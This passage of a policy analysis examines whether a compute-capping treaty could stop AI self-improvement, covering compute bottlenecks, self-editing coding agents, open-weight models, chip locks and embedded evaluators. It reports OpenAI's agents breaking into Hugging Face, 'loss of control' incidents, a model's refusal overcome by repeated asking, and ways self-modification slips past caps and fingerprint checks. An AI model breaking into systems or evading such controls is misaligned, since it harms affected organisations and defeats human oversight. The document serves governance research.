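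Small-scale progress has continued, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. With the same 700-fold reduction, a job that took 10²¹ FLOP in 2019 would now take three minutes on eight H100s. Gundlach's team found a gain of less than 100-fold at low compute, but measured it on runs far smaller than GPT-2's.

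The rate of algorithmic progress also matters for the compute cap on unattended training, which loosens as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite the MIT group's estimate that pretraining algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold a year, a low cap would loosen by a factor of 2.25 in two years, compared with nine at threefold a year.

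*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a more optimistic outlook for developers with little compute. In its model, they still catch up with the frontier in the long run, provided progress shared across the field doesn't fall to zero. If companies keep their best methods secret, catching up could take much longer.

### Training the successor

DeepSeek-V3 performed as well as or better than Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the training chip-hours, on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if they are accurate, the training run would have taken eight chips 40 years, and the model would not fit in their memory during training.

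The final training run also uses only part of a developer's research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, for Epoch AI. Both companies had used most of their research compute for other work, such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. A treaty that limited only the final run could therefore leave as much as 90% of a laboratory's research compute unrestricted.

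A project that copies a known result can avoid some of this exploration. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI still doubts that such copying is enough to close the gap with the leaders.

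### Running the AI researchers

Until this year, the cost of running agents was almost negligible for laboratories. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was spending more than $600 a day on them at the prices the company charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was spending more than $7,000. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's figures in which the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June, then rose steeply from late July. He guesses that this is when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. According to an October headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month.

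At $3 per chip-hour, $600 would rent eight H100s for a full day, and $7,000 would rent nearly a hundred. The agents probably use fewer chips, since customer prices include a margin. But the comparison suggests that one well-equipped researcher's agents could take up a large part of the eight-chip cluster, so a small project would have to divide its chips between running the agents and running their experiments.

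Large laboratories are making the same choice with far more chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that agents have become much more valuable to research. They also note that no laboratory publishes how much it spends on running agents compared with experiments and staff, the numbers an outsider would need most. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $110 million a day, though that includes the cost of serving customers.

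### The dispute over whether chips limit automated research

Suppose a laboratory had a million automated researchers and no more chips than before. Sceptics expect progress would soon slow, because machine learning depends on experiments and the researchers would be waiting for them to finish. Others think good enough researchers would need fewer experiments. If chips are the limit, a treaty that caps them would also hold back automated research, but if researchers can make up for missing chips, progress could speed up a great deal under the same cap.

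Economists describe the question with an "elasticity of substitution", written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model progress in algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour. The function *F* combines the two inputs, and σ determines how. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder or easier to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

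Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms also increase *L*, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier research found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. If σ is below 1, compute is the bottleneck, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

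They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, a company that could easily swap one for the other should have bought a lot more chips per employee. They tried two versions:

- **All research compute counts equally.** Here σ came out at 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.
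- **Only experiments close to the size of the largest models count.** These became more expensive as models grew, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but statistically this one is no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The dispute thus depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The later estimate for OpenAI implies that research compute was closer to nine times training compute, although it counts a broader range of work. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies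 knows whether it did.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson that he calls rough, argues that chips probably won't be the limit until late. He starts with the sceptics' own formula. With compute and labour weighted equally, the speed of progress relative to today is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is another way of writing σ, equal to (σ − 1)/σ. When ρ is negative and compute stays at its present level, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|). Sceptics at Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ about −0.4. That gives a ceiling of about six times today's speed. A ρ of −0.2 gives 32 times, and −0.1 gives about 1,000.

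He finds a ceiling of six hard to believe because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop bad ones early. Factories have few such shortcuts. Economists' estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers but not smarter ones. He also points out that laboratories can avoid large experiments by improving scaffolds or data.

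He disputes the claim that only near-frontier experiments count. The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, he argues, so the world can now run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and it did not. This is a strong objection to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, whose data are based on the assumption that the number of such experiments stayed constant. His preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, rests mostly on judgement and on conversations with researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year despite any bottleneck.

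In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to avoid estimating σ. They asked whether each gain in ability produces enough extra research to bring about the next gain. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, each additional point has historically taken about 15% more effective compute. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that 15% more research effort yields 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Self-improvement would then sustain itself, without additional chips or people, if a one-point gain made research at least 15% more productive.

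Their evidence puts the real figure lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found 1.4- to 2-fold gains, which would mean 2–4% per point. Over the same 16 points, a self-sustaining loop would have required about a tenfold gain.

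METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast does not contradict this, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff. But the 9% is an average over a period when agents went from barely useful to doing much of the coding, and the authors believe the return is rising. The inputs are so uncertain that the gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring.

They also show how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making inference faster, and less in designing new architectures, where checking takes a lot.

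Other work this year suggests that chips may not be the only limit. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a report in which Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard models wrongly assume researchers can divide their work without limit. Each doubling of the number of AI researchers may help less than the last because someone has to coordinate them and combine their results. An October paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), works out when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to later research.

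In these models, the ceiling limits how much a small covert project can speed up relative to its own starting pace. If automated researchers could make it at most 30 times as fast, a project that starts at a thousandth of a large laboratory's pace would still be much slower than a large laboratory that used no automated researchers.

### Systems that already improve themselves cheaply

Researchers have built self-improving agents on budgets far below those of the large laboratories. The best-known is the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that edits its own code. In each round, it picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, has that version propose and write a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. It archives every version that still works, even those that score worse than their parent, since a later change may build on them.

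Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a software-engineering test, from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, mostly in fees for commercial models. At $3 per chip-hour, the same money would rent eight H100s for more than five weeks, so the run was much bigger than the four-day example but still within reach of a university department.

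All of the improvement came from changes to the scaffold, such as better tools for editing files. The underlying model's weights never changed. Two comparison runs show that self-improvement accounted for some of the gains. Progress levelled off when the researchers kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed, so that it didn't benefit from earlier improvements. The agent made hardly any progress when they removed the archive and always built on the latest version.

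Several successors have refined the search, and they also change the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which version to modify based on how well its descendants perform as well as its own score. Live-SWE-Agent skips the separate search phase and rewrites its scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) builds on this work with a method it calls comparative evolution.

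Coding agents that edit their own scaffolds are the clearest published cases of self-modification, and a cap on training compute would not cover any of them. Getting better at writing code also helps these agents edit themselves, but the tests don't show that the improved agents are better at inventing training methods. The underlying model stays fixed, which probably also limits how much a better scaffold can help.

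An agent that improves the training process could go further, because its gains carry over into the next model's weights. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found algorithms that cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. That would save about 300,000 chip-hours on a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and one hour on the four-day job.

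## What widely held open weights change

A small project with eight H100s cannot train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but it can download one. A treaty that limits only new training leaves everyone free to start from models that others have already trained and published.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers do, ban accounts, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

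Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or see how they are used on private machines. It can delete its own download page, but other people will already have reposted the files. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it deters only people whom the developer could find and sue. The developer can also publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

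Anyone who holds the weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow without asking permission, and this can be cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

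Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, for instance to remove its refusals, though this may be unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

Another option is distillation, or training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's answers. Developers of closed models try to catch customers who harvest answers in bulk, but nobody monitors a model running on the holder's own chips. Finally, the holder can put the model in any scaffold, including one that lets it edit its own code or weights.

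### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest open models now come mainly from China. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. That is true for a hobbyist, but three H100s with 80 gigabytes each would be just enough to hold the model, and a server with eight could hold two copies. Each copy can serve many agents at once because the software processes requests in batches.

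*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Much smaller models are useful too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. This finding and most of the estimates below come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research.

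| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

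The October figure, the newest, doesn't show open models catching up. AISI had seen their lag in cyber capabilities narrow from 6–10 months during 2025, but warned that they might not repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

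The general figure of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for. The gap was almost twice as large on the private tests, which would turn four months into seven or eight. But private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

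None of these estimates covers AI research ability, and AISI says its results support no conclusions about other skills. It did find a larger gap on long attacks, where the model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps, than on short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But research also involves long tasks, so open models may lag further behind in research than in coding.

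### A frozen frontier and a small group that continues

Suppose governments reach an agreement and the largest developers stop training better models on 1 December 2026, but a small group with eight H100s ignores the agreement and continues from GLM-5.3.

The group starts perhaps half a year behind, but the frontier has stopped moving, so it no longer falls further back. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap in the first months of 2026 was 8 points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point takes about 15% more effective compute, and

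1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1.

To catch up with the frozen developers' released models, the group would therefore need the equivalent of about three times the computing power that went into its starting model. Better methods can make up part of that. The developers' unreleased models would be even further ahead.

The group would probably work on the scaffold first, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains that way on a small budget. It could then move on to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. GLM-5.3 is good evidence of how much post-training can add. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.3 was announced two months after GLM-5.2. It scored 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, up from 4.6, and 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests turning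 software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4.

Those are Z.ai's own figures, and Z.ai is a publicly listed company with far more than eight chips. Eight H100s can run GLM-5.3, but training it takes several times more memory, so the group would have to train a small add-on to the model, or distil it into a smaller model and train that. The group could probably match the frozen developers on a few kinds of task that it trained for heavily, but I doubt it could match them on the full range of tasks.

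It also could not train a new base model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would rule this out even for a slightly larger group. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take three weeks to reach the lower threshold and more than five and a half years to reach the upper one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which would take the same 16 chips 33 years.

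Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that the latter two were trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can therefore start from models trained with four or five times as much computation as the treaty would let a state use. A group without a large cluster would benefit from that past training but could not repeat it, or apply a better pretraining method at that scale if it discovered one.

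Many small groups improving an open model could together make more progress than one group alone. When someone posts an improved version online, everyone else can build on it, so improvements can accumulate without any group owning a large cluster. This would be easy to see, since it happens in public, but hard to stop if the participants live in countries outside the agreement.

A larger company that stayed out of an agreement would be a bigger problem than any small group. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

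### If the open model can do the research itself

Today a covert project needs chips and people who know how to use them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to track. Once a model can do that research, the project needs only chips and the model's weights, which are free to download if they have been published.

This helps the group with eight chips only modestly. The median OpenAI researcher's agents already cost about as much per day as renting eight H100s. If GLM-5.3 were as capable and cost half as much to run, the group's chips could support roughly as many agents as two such researchers use, with no chips left for experiments. Even if those agents worked day and night and shared everything they learned, the group would still be tiny.

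A state with 10,000 undeclared chips would gain far more. If it used half of them for agents at the same rate as OpenAI's median researcher, it could support about 600 well-equipped researchers and keep the other half for experiments. Such a state might have chips but few top scientists, and the open model would fill that gap. I think this is the most serious way open weights weaken an agreement, because the shortage of skilled people is one of the few things that limit a covert programme even if inspectors never find it.

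It is unclear when an open model will be good enough for autonomous self-improvement. If open models lag in research by the same four to seven months as in cyber, then between December 2026 and March 2027 they would match the Claude that "led" 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026. Applying the cyber lag to research is a guess, though. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai claims that GLM-5.2 was the best open model on PostTrainBench. In that test, agents try to improve a smaller model by post-training it, which is close to the self-modification a red line would cover. However, agents using closed frontier models made no substantial progress on open research questions in this year's shadow evaluation.

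If an open model reached that point, the group or state could feed each improvement back into the model doing the research. How far this could go would then depend on whether chips limit automated research, which is disputed.

### Withholding the weights of research-capable models

Scher proposes that governments try to stop developers from building models that can automate AI research and, if that fails, stop the weights from spreading.

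To prevent the ability from developing, he suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on research benchmarks. This would be very expensive for developers, since companies buy many of these models for coding. A low benchmark score also would not prove that the model lacked the ability.

Preventing the spread of weights is easier to accept. A developer that withholds a harmless model by mistake can still publish it later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model it has published. A treaty could therefore require a waiting period and outside tests before developers publish the weights of any model above a certain size. Few developers would need persuading, because a strong open model still starts with a large training run.

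Z.ai briefly held back GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai used the delay for security assessments and stronger safeguards, and limited the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release.

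The safeguards included systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these run alongside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but AISI says that holders of the weights can often reverse such training easily. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The two-week delay may have had other benefits, but it did not make this ability unavailable.

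Other Chinese companies have since gone further. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported on 17 November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the cyberattack capabilities of new models before release. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The same draft could restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials judge "world-leading". If that wording covers publishing weights, the rule could cut off much of the world's supply of the strongest open models, though Beijing would be acting for its own strategic reasons.

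All of this is about hacking. A developer can weaken hacking skills by leaving attack material out of the training data, which Xiaojian Li of the AI safety company Fangcun AI calls a good but imperfect balance of cost and effectiveness. I don't see how a developer could do the same for AI research, which uses the programming and mathematics that make the model useful in general. Z.ai did not set out to give GLM-5.3 its hacking skills, and writes that they "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew.

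The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A mandatory US licence might face a challenge on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights.

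The best open model available on the day a release limit takes effect would remain available permanently. Under a freeze it would stay close to the frontier, rather than soon going out of date as it would in ordinary competition. Each strong model that developers publish before an agreement therefore makes the agreement somewhat weaker.

### Chips that run only approved models

Governments could also leave the weights alone and restrict the chips. Scher discusses hardware that refuses to run any model capable of forbidden research.

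A list of approved models could identify each set of weights by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip would compute the fingerprint when it loads a model and refuse to run anything not on the list. Scher also considers a list of banned models, but if it relied on fingerprints, a cheat could evade it by changing a single weight. He thinks the difficulty of ruling out research ability favors a list of approved models.

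An approved list would stop a small group from running its modified GLM-5.3 on compliant chips. It would also stop a hospital that had tuned a model on its own records from using that model until someone approved the new version. A regulator would need a fast way to clear thousands of harmless modifications.

The regulator would also have to decide which models are safe to approve. Scher suggests filtering research material out of the training data, training the model to forget its research skills or refuse to use them, and testing whether it can still do research. He concedes that all of these methods have significant robustness problems.

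The chip would also not detect self-improvement that comes from putting an approved model in a much better scaffold, because the model's fingerprint stays the same. The group's eight H100s would keep working if they were outside the monitoring system. And chips would have to prove what they are running even though the hardware and software are proprietary.

The closest precedent Scher gives for locking chips is digital rights management, the locks that film and music companies put on their products, which he says has a poor track record. The comparison is partly unfair, because someone who breaks the lock on a film can share the film with everyone, while someone who breaks the lock on one chip can use only that chip, unless the same flaw works on all of them. But a state with its own engineers and physical possession of the chips would have plenty of time to look for such a flaw.

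Approved-model chips would be most useful in large commercial data centres, where they could stop a covert project from renting capacity to scale up what it had found on its own small cluster.

### Guarding weights against theft

Limits on publishing weights achieve little if someone can steal them. A file the size of GLM-5.3's smallest version takes 29 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. The largest closed models are probably bigger, but not so big that their size protects them. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

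A freeze would make stealing model weights more attractive. A stolen model normally loses much of its value within months, as its owner and competitors release better ones. Under an agreement that halted progress, it could stay the best in the world for years. A state that stole one would have no reason to publish it, so the other parties might never learn of the theft.

Algorithms are even harder to protect, since a useful trick may fit in a few lines. Scher mentions the "born secret" doctrine in the US Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon design information as classified by default. Applied to AI, the doctrine could make an academic's new training method a state secret before anyone had judged whether it mattered. He expects such secrecy to delay a covert project at first but to give no lasting assurance that the project hasn't advanced.

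Better security is still worth having, because it keeps weights away from criminals and smaller states. But negotiators should probably assume that the most capable intelligence services could start a covert project from a model close to the frontier.

### The argument over openness

Blanket bans on open weights have little support, even among companies that would gain from them. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed them in July, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

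Open models have practical benefits for ordinary users. AISI lists privacy, because no data goes back to the developer, and stability, because no provider can change or withdraw a model that a customer depends on. Competition among companies that host open models also pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

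Open weights also help outsiders check what models can do. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. The Fudan and Palisade researchers needed public weights to test whether models can copy themselves. Without open models, a small country's scientists would have to rely on whatever access American and Chinese companies chose to give them. Giving approved researchers restricted access to closed weights could replace much of this, but someone would have to decide whom to approve.

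Whether open weights help defenders is more contested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped American models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls that overstated because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

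This argument is weaker for self-improvement than for hacking. When a model finds a security flaw, the defender can use that finding to fix it. If someone else's system is improving itself, owning a similar system doesn't remove the danger. Supporters could reply that widely shared models at least prevent one actor from getting far ahead, but that only reassures people who fear a monopoly more than losing control of AI.

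I find the concern about concentrated power the hardest to answer. An agreement that froze development and stopped open releases would leave the best models with a handful of companies and two governments. Many developing countries already object to having so little say. The Manhattan Institute proposes a compromise for the United States. Laboratories would gain legal protection to cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. A treaty could adopt a similar schedule for older models, though it would rely on the same imperfect tests.

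Z.ai is both a signatory of the Global Call, listed under *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, and a leading publisher of open models. When it announced GLM-5.2 in June, its founder Jie Tang wrote that "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone", according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). The model's licence had "no regional limits". In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 under a more restrictive licence, arguing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model.

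The Global Call endorses no particular red line, so there is no formal contradiction. A conflict would arise if governments adopted the example red line in its FAQ, on self-improvement without human authorisation. Z.ai could require authorisation for a model on its own servers, but once it publishes a model's weights, whoever holds them decides whether to require it.

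## Checking declared laboratories and data centres

Inspectors can question people and read records only at declared sites, so those are the only places where they can find out whether a person authorised a piece of self-improvement.

Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes his proposal for regular tests for unexplained gains in ability. Eight of the 28 would help find covert projects, beginning with whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Twelve apply to declared organisations, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop capable models, algorithms and data from spreading. He informally ranks the mechanisms within each group, weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. For declared organisations, he ranks automated code review first and resident auditors second. For declared chips, he ranks reviewing training code for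 new methods first.

Scher works from a draft treaty that would halt frontier research, so his inspectors mostly check whether a given piece of work is forbidden. Under a rule that requires a person's decision at named steps, the work itself is legal, and the violation is doing it without that decision. Inspectors can use chips and code to establish what a laboratory did, but these are much worse evidence of who decided. Record-keeping, which Scher ranks tenth of twelve, is therefore far more useful under this kind of rule.

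### Auditors inside the laboratory

Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant to watch daily operations. Scher suggests that a treaty body could similarly place auditors in AI laboratories. An auditor would have a desk and a login, and could read code, attend meetings and question staff. Auditors would learn more this way than from any other check about how a laboratory really works, including whether engineers read what they approve. They would still miss anything that nobody mentioned or wrote down, and anything they didn't have time to read.

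The outside researchers who went into OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July had too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, had two days on site at first and six in total. They "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. A resident auditor would have months, but a frontier laboratory may change its methods every few weeks, so the auditor would have to keep relearning what normal activity looks like. Nuclear inspectors can learn this more easily because a reactor does much the same thing every day.

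AI companies have begun a voluntary version of this. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a document at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

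Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. METR followed, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access.

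According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. An inspector enforcing a ban on new algorithms would need to see the architecture, but one checking only whether people had approved each step probably would not.

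OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four research organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi goes through the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table lists them beside Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
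| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with access that OpenAI agrees to |
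| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the inside of models | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. That check is the closest to a treaty inspector's job, and thezvi calls it the primary function of an embedded evaluator. The omission stands out because California sued OpenAI at around the same time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

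Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An inspector checking approvals would want that access, since an engineer might message a colleague asking them to approve a change now and review it the next day. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't cleared in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Staff may still be wary of talking, as thezvi notes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they had shared information in an outside collaboration.

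The companies' main objection is that evaluators could leak trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. One safeguard under discussion was to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. This seems to have little downside, except that qualified evaluators are scarce. Another was to have the laboratory's employees watch the evaluators at work, which would harm evaluations more because staff are less likely to speak freely in front of a colleague.

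Disputes over redactions are harder to avoid, and they would be worse under a treaty, where the auditor might be a citizen of the rival state. Nuclear agreements let a government reject particular inspectors. That helps if it suspects an individual of spying, but not if it fears letting any foreigner read its most valuable code.

Evaluators also worry about their independence. The companies choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits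 on access. A treaty body paid by its member states would avoid the commercial conflict, but those states could then pressure it.

### Software that reads the code

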